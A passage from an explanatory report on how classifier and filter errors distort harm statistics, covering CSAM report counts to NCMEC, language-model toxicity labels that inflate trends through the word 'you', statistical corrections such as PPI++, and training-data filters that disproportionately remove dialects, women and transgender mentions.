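| 90% | 0.1% | 0.06% |

These error rates are invented, and OpenAI may have corrected its estimates. But the post is consistent with any of the three rows, and the highest true rate is about five times the lowest.

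Figures for users are especially sensitive to false alarms if the company counts anyone with at least one flagged message. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000. Someone who sends 50 harmless messages in a week has a 0.05% chance of being counted by mistake, which is a third of the published 0.15%. Heavy users would be counted by mistake more often than occasional ones, and the reported rate could rise just because people sent more messages.

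OpenAI's estimates don't yet show a trend. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has become better at recognising signs of risk spread over a long conversation or several separate ones, but it gives no new rates. If OpenAI also starts using this context when it counts cases, it will find some that it previously missed, and the published rate could rise even if no more users were in distress. OpenAI cautioned in 2025 that later measurements may not be directly comparable.

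### Reports to NCMEC

The number of reports depends on how hard companies look for harmful content as well as on how much of it exists. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports of child sexual exploitation with some link to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Early coverage, such as HSToday's *Surge in Online Crimes Against Children Driven by AI*, said the rise from 6,835 such reports in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025 reflected the growing misuse of AI to create sexual content involving children.

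Most of the increase came from one company searching its own training data. In January 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* reported that Amazon had sent NCMEC hundreds of thousands of items found in data collected for its AI models. These reports caused confusion because, as Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, NCMEC's reporting form has a single checkbox for generative AI. Companies tick it when they find an AI-generated image, but also when a user uploads a known abuse image with a prompt, or when a scan of training data finds a match. In the first half of 2025, about 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-linked reports cited in the press came from Amazon, and the company said none of them concerned AI-generated material.

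Pfefferkorn at first took Amazon's reports to be matches with known abuse images. She then learned that Amazon had deliberately set its threshold low to avoid missing anything, which meant many false alarms. Amazon (2026) later told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that it had reported 1,098,047 items from public web data in 2025, and that human reviewers had confirmed only 4,376 of them as child sexual abuse material. The scan's precision was therefore 0.4%. Amazon withdrew the other 1,093,671 reports.

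The scan's false alarm rate was nevertheless very low. Amazon says it scanned billions of items. If that means at least two billion, the scan wrongly flagged at most about one harmless item in 1,800. Abuse material was so rare in the data that even this rate produced 250 false alarms for every confirmed item. The 4,376 confirmed items don't show how much the scan missed, because only flagged items were reviewed.

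Amazon's reports of child sexual abuse material rose or fell between 2024 and 2025 depending on which 2025 reports are counted. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) gives 64,195 reports from Amazon and its subsidiaries in 2024. In 2025 they filed 1,120,171 reports, a seventeenfold increase, but only 26,500 of these concerned confirmed material, which is 59% below the 2024 total. Neither comparison is good evidence of the amount of abuse material online, because Amazon changed how much data it scanned, and the 2024 total may include false alarms that nobody has gone back to check.

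AI-linked reports from sources other than Amazon also rose sharply, to about 400,000 in 2025. In 2024, the Amazon account that later sent the training-data reports filed 30,759 reports, according to Pfefferkorn. If all of those were among that year's 67,000 AI-linked reports, other sources sent about 36,000 in 2024, and their reports rose roughly elevenfold the next year.

Some of that increase probably reflects more abuse, but it's impossible to tell from the totals how much, because a company that starts checking uploads to its image tools will send more reports even if its users behave as before. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* attributes more than 182,000 of the 2025 reports to offenders who possessed AI-generated abuse material, created it or tried to. More than 145,000 of these concerned people who used AI tools on existing abuse files without a text prompt. Only about 7,000 concerned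 users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse images. Another 133,000 AI-linked reports contained too little information to determine how anyone had used AI.

By November 2026, researchers were using the lower total. A study by Childlight, a child safety institute, covered in IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%*, gives an increase from 4,700 reports in 2023 to more than 400,000 in 2025. These figures are consistent with leaving out Amazon's reports. Childlight's researchers cautioned that changes in detection and reporting may explain part of the rise.

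New legal duties to report harmful content can raise reported figures, as better detection can. Reports of child sex trafficking to NCMEC rose by 323% in 2025, after a 2024 American law began requiring companies to report it. NCMEC believes the reports now give a more realistic picture of how much trafficking takes place online, which would mean that earlier figures were too low.

Counting only the images that people have confirmed excludes most false alarms. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* reports that analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation confirmed 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in all of 2025. That is nearly three times the 2025 pace, and it is stronger evidence of a real increase than the number of AI-linked reports. The confirmed count still depends on how many images reach the analysts.

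Amazon's own figures, by contrast, are likely to fall. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* notes that people at Amazon now review what the scans find on the public web before the company reports it. If Amazon scanned the same data again and confirmed the same 4,376 items, it would send about 1.09 million fewer reports than in 2025, even though the data would contain the same amount of abuse material.

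## When do a filter's errors create trends and differences that do not exist?

Many statistics on harmful content compare two groups, two websites or two years. If a filter's error rates are the same for both, the measured difference is usually smaller than the real one but in the same direction. If the error rates differ, the filter can create a false difference, or hide or reverse a real one.

Suppose 4% of the posts on one forum are harmful and 2% on another, and a filter has 70% recall and a 1% false alarm rate on both. It flags about 3.8% of posts on the first forum and 2.4% on the second, so the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.4. With equal error rates,

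**measured difference = (r − f) × true difference**

Here r − f, recall minus the false alarm rate, is 0.69. As long as this factor is positive, the more harmful forum still appears more harmful.

Now suppose 2% of posts are harmful on both forums and the filter raises no false alarms, but its recall is 90% on the first forum and 60% on the second. The measured rates are 1.8% and 1.2%, so the first forum appears to have 50% more harmful content than the second. If the true rate on the second forum were 2.5%, its measured rate would be 1.5%, and it would still appear to have less harmful content than the first when it actually had more.

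A small difference in the false alarm rate can distort the measured rate even more. At a prevalence of 2%, raising the false alarm rate by one percentage point raises the measured rate by almost a point, which is more than the 0.6 points lost to the lower recall. The toxicity classifier that Sabadin and colleagues tested flagged more of the harmless sentences in Portuguese than in French, so its measured rates could differ between the two languages even in a collection that contains no hate.

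### A trend that came from the word "you"

Researchers have reported that online discussions become more toxic as people reply. Most of these measurements relied on Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, and many future ones will probably use language models. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tested whether language models find the same trends as people do.

Yue and Vance used 1.25 million comments from news sites, arranged in about 271,000 reply threads. Crowd raters had already judged each comment without seeing the one it answered. Yue and Vance counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters did, which made 7.6% of the comments toxic. Claude Haiku 5.5 and a small Qwen model then labelled all the comments, and five other language models labelled a sample of about 61,000.

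Haiku flagged as toxic 12% of the harmless comments that contained no "you" or related word such as "your", and 51% of those that contained four or more such words. A single crowd rater, checked against the majority of the other raters, wrongly flagged 6% of the first group and 10% of the second. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

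This matters for the trend because people address each other more often deep in a thread. A second-person word appears in 23% of harmless comments that start a thread and in 61% of those at least six replies down. With each reply level, toxicity rises by 0.93 percentage points according to Haiku's labels but falls by 0.12 points according to the crowd's.

The same errors distorted other comparisons. The share of toxic comments rose with thread length under both sets of labels, but almost 13 times as steeply under Haiku's as under the crowd's. Yue and Vance also compared the share of toxic comments on 14 news sites, two sites at a time. The crowd's labels showed a clear difference in 74 pairs, and Haiku's labels reversed the order in 16 of those.

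### Three parts of a measured trend

Yue and Vance prove that any measured slope of this kind is the sum of three parts:

**measured slope = (r − f) × true slope + A + C**

The first part is the true slope after the usual shrinking. A is the contribution of false alarms that are more common at some depths than at others, and C is the same for correct detections. If the filter's error rates don't depend on depth, A and C are zero on average, and the slope can only shrink. The published figures for Haiku give approximately these values:

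| Part of Haiku's measured slope | Points per reply level |
|---|---:|
| True slope of −0.12, shrunk by a factor of about 0.46 | −0.06 |
| False alarms that vary with depth (A) | +0.95 |
| Correct detections that vary with depth (C) | +0.04 |
| Measured slope | +0.93 |

Almost all of the trend comes from false alarms. Anyone with human labels can check for this by calculating the slope among only the comments that people called harmless. Every flag on those comments is a false alarm, so the flag rate should stay level. Haiku's flag rate rose by 1.02 points per reply level, while a single rater's rose by 0.01.

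To test whether pronouns caused the false alarms, Yue and Vance applied a fixed rule to 24,116 comments that changed only "you" to "they" or "them". Haiku then labelled the originals and the rewritten versions in one shuffled batch. The gap between Haiku's slope and the crowd's fell by two thirds, from 1.23 points to 0.40. The opposite edit, changing "they" to "you" in harmless replies, raised Haiku's flag rate from 9.8% to 14.6%. People did not rate the edited comments, and some insults may really be milder in the third person, but this is unlikely to explain such a large effect on comments that raters had found harmless.

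Haiku might instead have detected rudeness that the raters missed. Some evidence supports this. Among the harmless comments, votes for an attack on someone's identity and rejections by the sites' moderators both increase with depth, but at most a quarter as much as Haiku's false alarms. Among comments with no negative votes, however, Haiku still flagged far more of those containing "you". A separate group of raters, who saw the comment being answered, also found that toxicity fell slightly with depth, as the original raters had.

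Giving Haiku more information or instructions didn't reduce the false rise. Among replies, the rise grew from 1.29 to 1.59 points when Haiku also received the comment being answered. It also grew when Haiku was told that addressing someone is not toxic in itself, and when Haiku reasoned at length before answering.

The distortion arose partly because Haiku flagged 22% of all comments, about three times as many as the crowd. Yue and Vance therefore asked it to rate comments from 0 to 100 and set the threshold so that it flagged as many as the crowd did. This reduced the distortion to 0.39 points. Even at the crowd's flag rate, all seven models flagged harmless comments with four or more second-person words at least three times as often as those with none. For Google's Gemma, however, the effect on the slope was too small to distinguish from zero.

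The false rise also does not appear in every dataset. On Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia discussion pages, Haiku still flagged harmless comments more often if they contained "you", but by only 3 to 8 points when its prompt asked about the same kind of harm as the raters had judged. On Reddit, hate speech fell by 2.52 points per reply level according to human labels and by 1.19 according to Haiku's, which is closer to the ordinary shrinking of a trend. In conversations between people and chatbots, Haiku was no more likely to flag harmless messages if they contained "you". A company that measures trends in its own chatbot logs may therefore not have this problem, though its filter could react the same way to some other feature.

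### Why a high agreement score is not enough

Before using a classifier, researchers usually compare its labels with people's on a few hundred items and report a score such as Cohen's kappa. That score depends on the number of correct detections and false alarms, but a trend also depends on where in a conversation they occur. False alarms concentrated in the deepest replies make toxicity appear to rise over the conversation, while the same number in the opening comments make it appear to fall.

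Yue and Vance calculated how much a classifier's errors can distort a trend. On the news comments, a classifier with a kappa of 0.9 that flagged as many comments as the crowd could produce any slope from −1.30 to +1.65 points per reply level. The trend could therefore go in either direction, even though the classifier's kappa is far higher than a single human rater's 0.43.

These are the worst possible arrangements of errors, and real classifiers did better. On six of the seven sets of comments in the study, classifiers with higher agreement distorted the depth trend less, and no classifier with a kappa of at least 0.6 reversed a trend. But agreement was a poor guide to choosing among the language models. When all seven models flagged about as many comments as the crowd did, the two Claude models agreed most with the crowd but also distorted the trend most.

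Correcting a measured trend for a filter's average error rates can make it less accurate. For a slope, the equivalent of the Rogan-Gladen correction is to divide by r − f, which undoes the shrinking. For Haiku, r − f is about 0.46, so the correction turns a slope of 0.93 into 2.02, more than doubling the false alarms' contribution along with everything else. In 56% of 441 combinations of classifier, data and trend, this correction moved the result further from the human one.

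### False findings in regressions

Researchers often put a classifier's labels into a regression, a model that estimates how several factors relate to an outcome. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) shows that even an accurate classifier can hide a real relationship or produce a false one.

Researchers compared Perspective's labels with human labels on 448,000 news comments. Perspective was right 92% of the time, but it wrongly labeled comments as toxic more often when the writer mentioned their race or ethnicity. The correlation between these mentions and the errors was only 0.12. The researchers then ran two regressions, one with the human labels and one with Perspective's.

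The first regression used likes and toxicity to predict whether a comment mentioned its writer's identity. Likes had a direct relationship with these mentions when the regression used human labels, but the relationship was not detectable with Perspective's labels. The second regression predicted toxicity from likes and identity. Human labels showed no detectable effect of likes, but Perspective's labels showed a small negative effect, which a researcher could have published as a finding.

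Even random errors can create a false difference when a regression includes several factors. Suppose political comments get fewer likes only because they are more often toxic. With perfect toxicity labels, a regression would attribute the whole difference to toxicity. If some labels are wrong at random, the regression can't fully account for toxicity and attributes part of its effect to politics. In a simple comparison of two groups, errors that are equally common in both only shrink the result, but TeBlunthuis and colleagues warn that researchers often apply this rule far more widely.

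A review of 48 studies that used text classifiers, published between 2013 and 2021, found that 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, but only one used a method to correct the errors. The researchers then tested four correction methods on simulated data. In one simulation, where the classifier was 74% accurate and its mistakes were related to the outcome, the uncorrected estimate had the wrong sign.

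Of the four methods, only their own worked in every situation they tried. It uses a few hundred human labels to model how the classifier's output depends on the true label and on the other factors. It recovered the right answers from classifiers that were only 72% to 74% accurate, but it relies on that model being correct. A researcher who doesn't suspect that "you" matters could easily leave it out of the model.

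### When the measuring tool changes

A comparison over time can mislead simply because the classifier has changed. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored a standard set of about 100,000 text snippets that Perspective had first scored by September 2020. Under the original scores, 21,744 snippets counted as toxic, but only 11,676 did when the same text was rescored in February 2023.

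Jigsaw had retrained Perspective in the meantime and had not announced every update. The retraining also affected HELM, a public ranking of language models, because Perspective had scored different models' answers at different times. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the answers in April 2023, an OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd of 37, although its answers were the same. Recently added models kept their scores, so the older ones had looked worse partly because their answers were scored earlier.

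The obvious solution, rescoring old text with Perspective, will soon be impossible. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day. Jigsaw stopped taking requests from new users after February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) identifies 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. It also publishes Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, so that researchers can still measure how a new classifier's verdicts differ from Perspective's on the same snippets. The archive contains identifiers and scores but not the text, which researchers need to get from the original datasets, and some of it may have disappeared. The archive also can't show how earlier versions of Perspective would have scored the snippets.

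A single conversion factor between the old and new tools won't be enough to join two series. Suppose researchers adjust Haiku's threshold until it flags the same share of the archive as Perspective did. If later data contain more replies addressed to "you", Haiku will still show a rise in toxicity that Perspective might not have shown. Yue and Vance couldn't get access to Perspective, so they used Detoxify, an open classifier trained on data from Jigsaw. Its labels barely changed with reply depth. A reader who compared an old study based on such a tool with a new one based on Haiku could conclude that people had begun to escalate their arguments, when only the tool had changed.

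A change in how much of each text a tool examines can also create a false trend. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit missing from its published documentation. If its replacement examines whole comments, it will find abuse beyond that limit, and measured toxicity could jump in January 2027 for that reason alone.

Researchers can avoid another break of this kind by using an open model and keeping a copy of the exact version. OpenAI's free moderation service doesn't guarantee a fixed version. Hartmann and colleagues note that the model behind its "latest" label may change, and they recommend using the archive only for historical comparisons and basing new measurements on human labels wherever possible.

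### Correcting a trend with randomly chosen human labels

The most reliable remedy doesn't require researchers to know why a classifier makes mistakes. They draw a random sample in which every item has a known chance of selection, have people label it, and use the classifier's errors in the sample to correct its results for the whole collection:

**corrected total = sum of all predictions + sum over the sample of (human label − prediction) / chance of selection**

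Suppose a comment had a 1 in 50 chance of selection, the classifier gave it a 0.9 probability of being toxic, and people judged it harmless. It stands for 50 comments, so it lowers the estimated number of toxic comments by 50 × 0.9, or 45. To estimate a slope, the calculation also gives each comment a weight, which is positive for deep replies and negative for comments near the start of a thread. Haiku's false alarms on "you" would appear in the sample at the depths where they occur, and the calculation would subtract them there.

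Prediction-powered inference, which can correct a company's overall rate of harmful content, works this way. But its simplest form can be less precise than using the human labels alone. In the million-document case, the filter flags 2.9% of documents, and only 31% of those are harmful. If people label 5,000 random documents, an estimate from those labels alone has a typical error of 0.14 percentage points. Adding the filter's classifications at full weight raises the error to 0.20 points, because most of the flags are false alarms.

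A later version, PPI++, solves this by giving the classifier a weight, λ:

**estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (filter's overall rate − filter's rate in the sample)**

Setting λ to 0 leaves out the filter, and setting it to 1 gives the simple method. Chen and colleagues report a formula for the best λ, which gives about 0.31 in this case and reduces the typical error to 0.12 points. They prove that, for yes-or-no labels and large samples, no other method using the same information and no further assumptions can do better than PPI++ with the best λ.

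Design-based supervised learning applies the same kind of correction to regressions in which the classifier's label is the outcome. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 18 social science classification tasks. The method's estimates had little bias, and its confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. Its guarantee depends on how researchers draw the sample for human labeling, so it holds even if the classifier is poor, but the human labels have to be accurate.

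Threadsafe, which Yue and Vance developed, samples more selectively. After a small pilot, it picks comments in four rounds, favouring those that could change the trend most and whose labels are hardest to predict. The weighting in the formula above corrects for the uneven sampling. In simulations, the researchers hid the human labels in fully labelled collections, revealed only those each method selected, and checked how often the method's 95% interval contained the true value. The figures in brackets are the worst results for any combination of classifier, collection and measure.

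| Method | Coverage with 250 labels | Coverage with 1,000 to 8,000 labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Threadsafe | 94.9% (92%) | 94.9% (92%) |
| Design-based supervised learning | 93.1% (79%) | 94.4% (87%) |
| PPI++ | 89.1% (55%) | 93.8% (68%) |
| Human labels alone, uniform sample | 90.3% (59%) | 94.2% (80%) |
| Scores calibrated on a uniform sample | 21.4% (0%) | 9.0% (0%) |

The last method converts a classifier's scores into probabilities that are right on average, then adds them up without correcting for where the errors fall. With more labels, its interval contains the true value less often because it narrows around the wrong value.

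PPI++ and design-based supervised learning did worse than Threadsafe here mainly because they drew uniform samples. Some of the trends depend heavily on a few comments in short threads, and a uniform sample of 250 may include hardly any of them. The gap would probably be smaller for an overall rate. Yue and Vance also chose Threadsafe's settings using classifiers on the same collections, though Threadsafe did equally well with four classifiers they had held out.

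On the news comments, 250 labels give a typical margin of error of 1.34 points per reply level, too wide to rule out Haiku's rise of 0.93. With 1,000 labels, the margin is 0.54, narrow enough to rule out that rise. Even 8,000 labels, with a margin of 0.16, can't confirm that toxicity falls, because the true slope is only −0.12. Labeling 1,000 comments takes about 33 hours of work if four people judge each comment and spend 30 seconds each time.

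Some questions need many more labels. To measure whether toxic comments attract toxic replies, people have to label both the comment and its reply, and detecting a classifier's error usually took 8,000 to 16,000 labels or more. The answer also depends on how many people judge each comment. When Yue and Vance used all the available raters, replies to toxic comments were 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as replies to harmless ones. With one randomly chosen rater per comment, the figure was 1.63. Two research teams could therefore correct their classifiers properly and still publish different results because one used more raters per comment.

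## Whose writing and images do filters remove, and what does that do to the data left over?

Human labels can correct a misleading statistic, but they can't restore pages that a filter has deleted from a training set. If the filter deletes one group's pages more often than everyone else's, that group's writing makes up a smaller share of the training data. If the filter also misses hostile text about the group, a larger share of the remaining text about them may be hostile.

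### Dialects in C4

The makers of C4 used a blocklist meant for search suggestions, and it deleted pages on medicine, law and politics along with pornography. Dodge and colleagues also measured its effect on different varieties of English, using a statistical model that assigns a text to a dialect by its wording. They drew on a model built from 60 million tweets with known locations and census figures on race and ethnicity. The blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English.

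To see how unequal removal rates change a collection, suppose group A wrote 100,000 pages and group B wrote 900,000, and a filter removes 40% of A's pages and 5% of B's.

| | Pages before | Removed | Pages left | Share before | Share after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Group A | 100,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 10% | 6.6% |
| Group B | 900,000 | 45,000 | 855,000 | 90% | 93.4% |

Group A loses about a third of its share. A developer who looked through the removed pages might not notice, because more than half of them came from group B. The change depends on the fraction of each group's pages that the filter keeps. If it removes a fraction a of A's pages and b of B's, then

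**A's pages per page of B's, after ÷ before = (1 − a) / (1 − b)**

Here that is 0.60 / 0.95, or 0.63. For African American and White-aligned English in C4, it is 0.58 / 0.938, or 0.62.

African American English was rare in C4 even before the blocklist was applied, so the blocklist was not the main cause. The dialect makes up 0.07% of the finished collection and, judging from the removal rates, made up only about 0.11% before the blocklist. The web crawl may have contained few such pages. Earlier steps may have deleted others, since C4 kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark and documents that a language filter rated at least 99% likely to be English. The model used to identify the dialect was built from tweets and may also fail to recognise it on web pages.

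Dodge and colleagues did not label the deleted documents in each dialect as harmful or harmless, so the removal rates also don't show how many deletions were false alarms. The blocklist includes a word that is a slur from outsiders but often friendly between Black speakers, which probably explains part of the gap between dialects. Pornographic pages might also be more common among the documents the model classified as African American English.

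The researchers did read some of the deleted documents that mentioned identity. Of the 22 kinds of mention they searched for, words for sexual orientation were most strongly associated with deletion. In a random sample of 50 deleted documents, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were not offensive or sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most deletions in this small sample therefore did what the blocklist's users wanted, but a substantial minority removed ordinary writing about gay people.

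The blocklist also affected how models trained on C4 process words. Google built the English vocabulary of T5, an early language model, from the filtered text. Because the blocklist kept "sex" out of that text, T5 has no token for the word and splits it into "s" and "ex".

### When filtering makes the remaining text worse

A filter raises the share of harmful text in a collection when it removes a larger fraction of the harmless text than of the harmful text. The word list that Sabadin and colleagues tested in English flagged 52.7% of harmless sentences and 39.3% of implicitly hateful ones. At those rates, filtering 900 harmless and 100 implicitly hateful sentences would leave about 426 harmless and 61 hateful ones, raising the hateful share from 10% to 12.5%.

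Those test sentences were deliberately hard, and filters usually do better across a whole collection. But their false alarms can concentrate on harmless text about the same subjects as the harmful text. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, tested a filter that doesn't depend on single words. They wrote short statements of views they wanted to remove, such as white supremacist claims. A language model calculated how likely each statement was to follow the opening of a web page. If a statement was too likely, the filter removed the page.

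Eleven people at Cohere, the researchers' company, labelled a sample of pages. They used a separate category for pages that describe harmful views without endorsing them, such as a history of racism, or argue against them.

| Human label | Share of pages marked for removal | Share of pages kept |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 9.43% | 0.66% |
| Describes or opposes harmful views | 5.86% | 0.80% |
| Other harmless pages | 83.16% | 92.66% |
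| Unreadable or not in English | 1.55% | 5.88% |

The final filter removed 3.7% of the collection. If the percentages in the table apply to that filter, it removed about 35% of the harmful pages, 22% of the pages that describe or oppose harmful views, and 3% of other harmless pages. The harmful share of the collection would have fallen from about 1% to 0.66%. But the filter would have been nearly seven times as likely to remove an anti-racist page as a page about gardening.

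### Filters for quality and language

Developers also remove pages for reasons other than harm. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied ten filters that developers had used to select English or "high quality" pages. They found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and used that page to identify the owner's interests, occupation and location. They then ran the filters on another page from each site.

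Some of the quality filters are classifiers that score a page by its resemblance to a reference collection, such as Wikipedia or pages that Reddit users had linked to. In practice, they selected by topic. When the researchers kept only the highest-scoring 10% of pages, the Reddit-based filter kept 32% of pages from news and media sites. When they removed the lowest-scoring 10%, a filter based on Wikipedia, books and Reddit links removed 33% of home inspectors' pages. Those pages scored low because few pages in the reference collections resemble them, not because anyone had judged them badly written.

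One language filter, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from a site associated with East Asia as a page from a site associated with Northern Europe. Some of the East Asian pages contained Chinese or another language as well as English, and the filters sometimes misclassified English passages that contained foreign names as another language. The topics of Asian sites explained only part of the difference.

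CLD2 removed only about 5% of pages overall, so the effect was smaller than the ratio suggests. If it removed 4% of Northern European pages and 9.6% of East Asian ones, the number of East Asian pages per Northern European page would fall by only 6%. These losses add up when a developer uses several filters, and three independent filters with this effect would reduce the number by 17%.

Not every pattern favoured wealthier or more powerful groups. The filters kept individuals' pages more often than organisations' pages, although Lucy and colleagues had expected them to favour organisations' polished writing. The researchers found no significant relationship between a country's economic output and its pages' quality scores, and only a small one between an occupation's prestige and its pages' scores. The study did not measure race or gender. It also included only pages that had already passed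 one English filter, so it probably missed some of the pages that language filters affect most.

### Seven systems on the same sentences

In an audit published in June 2026, Stranisci and colleagues compared four training-data filters with three guard models on sentences from about 103,000 English documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The filters were a list of slurs, the sexual word list behind the C4 blocklist, and two classifiers, Dolma and HateBERT. The researchers searched the sentences for words that describe gender or nationality and looked up named people in a public database.

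The table shows the percentage of sentences that each system flagged, according to whom the sentence mentions.

| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Slur list | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Sexual word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| HateBERT classifier | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama Guard | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
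| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

The sexual word list and all three guard models flagged mentions of transgender people about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender (non-transgender) people. They also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. But Llama Guard and MD-Judge flagged mentions of non-binary people slightly less often than mentions of men.

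It is unclear which sentences these percentages describe. Stranisci and colleagues state that they used only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. If so, the four filters' rates would have to add up to at least 100% for every group, but for cisgender people they add up to 77%.

Selecting only flagged sentences can by itself create a difference between groups. Suppose the sexual word list flags 20 of every 1,000 sentences about either group, and the other filters flag another 20 about cisgender people but only 5 about transgender people. The sexual word list would then account for 50% of the flagged sentences about cisgender people and 80% of those about transgender people, even though it flags both groups equally often. The guard models' higher rates are better evidence because those models weren't used to select the sentences, but the selected sentences about transgender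 people could still have been more sexual on average.

The most extreme results were for sentences that mention Central America or its people. The sexual word list flagged 99.3% of them, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama Guard 95.9%. Llama Guard's rate for other regions was 26.2%. Stranisci and colleagues do not give the number of Central American sentences, but there must have been at least 400, because the slur list flagged 0.2% of them. Rates this close to 100% suggest that many of the sentences came from a few repeated pages, such as sexual advertisements. The paper's margins of error treat each sentence as independent, so they would be far too narrow if the same page appeared hundreds of times. The result is therefore weak evidence about how filters treat Central Americans in general.

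The guard models also tended to agree with the sexual word list, with a kappa of 0.25 for Llama Guard and about 0.50 for each of the other two. Some kinds of text may therefore be filtered out twice, first when the word list removes them from the training data and again when a guard model blocks similar text written by a chatbot.

Of the sentences that passed all four filters, the guard models classified between 1.5% and 4.2% as unsafe. Many of these concerned privacy, intellectual property or toxicity, but among those that Qwen3Guard flagged, 24.0% concerned non-violent crime and 19.7% were sexual. An advertisement for cannabis sweets passed all four filters, while Dolma flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts. These percentages depend on the guard models' classifications, which are also sometimes wrong.

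The two students who reviewed 500 of the sentences would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guard models flagged. Their most common reasons for keeping a sentence were that it gave practical information (76 sentences), expressed a political view (54) or represented a group (37). Their most common reason for removing one was that it treated sex workers as commodities (41).

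The students' answers depended on how they weighed the two harms. They recommended keeping an advertisement for "call girls in Hyderabad" because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. All three guard models classified it as unsafe, and many developers would probably remove it too.

The students wanted to keep most sentences, flagged or not. Their published agreement figures imply that they would have kept about 91% of the whole sample if removing a sentence required both students to want it gone. The rates for flagged sentences are almost the same. A flag was therefore a poor guide to what the students would remove from this sample, but two people's views of 500 sentences, many of them chosen because the systems disagreed, can't establish how often filters are wrong across the web.

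### Women in image training data

Filters on images can change the balance between groups in the same way. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company filtered violent and sexual images from the training data of DALL·E 2, an image generator it released in 2022. The filters removed about 5% of the images, most of which did not break OpenAI's policy. After filtering, the word "woman" was 14% less frequent in the remaining captions, while "man" was only 6% less frequent.

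OpenAI tested the effect on GLIDE, an earlier image generator, by training one version on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data. When asked for "a ceo", the version trained on unfiltered data produced mostly men, and the version trained on filtered data produced almost only men. OpenAI suggests that the original data may have shown women in sexual contexts more often, or that the filters may have been more likely to misclassify images of women as sexual.

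The change in the captions seems too small to explain this result by itself. If "woman" and "man" had been equally common before filtering, reductions of 14% and 6% would have left them split 48% to 52%. The filters may have removed far more women from some kinds of image than from others, which an average over all captions would hide. The model may also have exaggerated a small imbalance.

OpenAI tried to restore the balance by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. Its example is a collection of images, half of cats and half of dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cat images and 75% of the dog images, only a third of the remaining images show dogs. Counting each remaining dog image twice restores the even split.

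For real images, nobody has to list the groups in advance. OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and used the ratio of the two probabilities as the weight:

**weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)**

If the classifier gives an image an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered collection, the image's weight is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. The filters often removed images of this kind, so each one left has to count for more. OpenAI deliberately used a simple classifier, which recognised only broad kinds of image, because a more powerful one might have learned the filters' exact rule.

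With the weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within 1% of their original values. When OpenAI trained the filtered GLIDE model further with the weights, its images also became much more like the unfiltered model's on the examples where bias had appeared.

Reweighting only changes how much the remaining data counts, so if a filter removed every photograph of women swimming, reweighting could not restore those scenes. It could also increase the influence of sexual images that the filter missed, because they resemble the images it removed and so may get high weights.

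For its next image generator, OpenAI made its broad training-data filters for sexual and violent images less strict and added narrower ones for important kinds of harm, such as graphic sexual images and hateful symbols. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), this gave OpenAI more training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women. An early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes produced suggestive images from harmless prompts, especially images of women. OpenAI added a filter that checks every finished image, but it doesn't attribute the suggestive images to the looser training-data filters.

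### Image prompts in five dialects

Dialect also affects the filters that check users' requests for images. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) used a language model to rewrite each of 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts from standard American English into five other dialects. They then ran the originals and the rewrites through three text filters, NSFW-T, LatentGuard and OpenAI's moderation service. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of harmless prompts that the filter flagged, and the second is the percentage of harmful prompts that it missed.

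| English dialect | NSFW-T | LatentGuard | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard American | 15.6 / 28.4 | 3.8 / 62.7 | 0.2 / 70.0 |
| African American | 32.4 / 11.9 | 8.1 / 47.6 | 0.1 / 73.1 |
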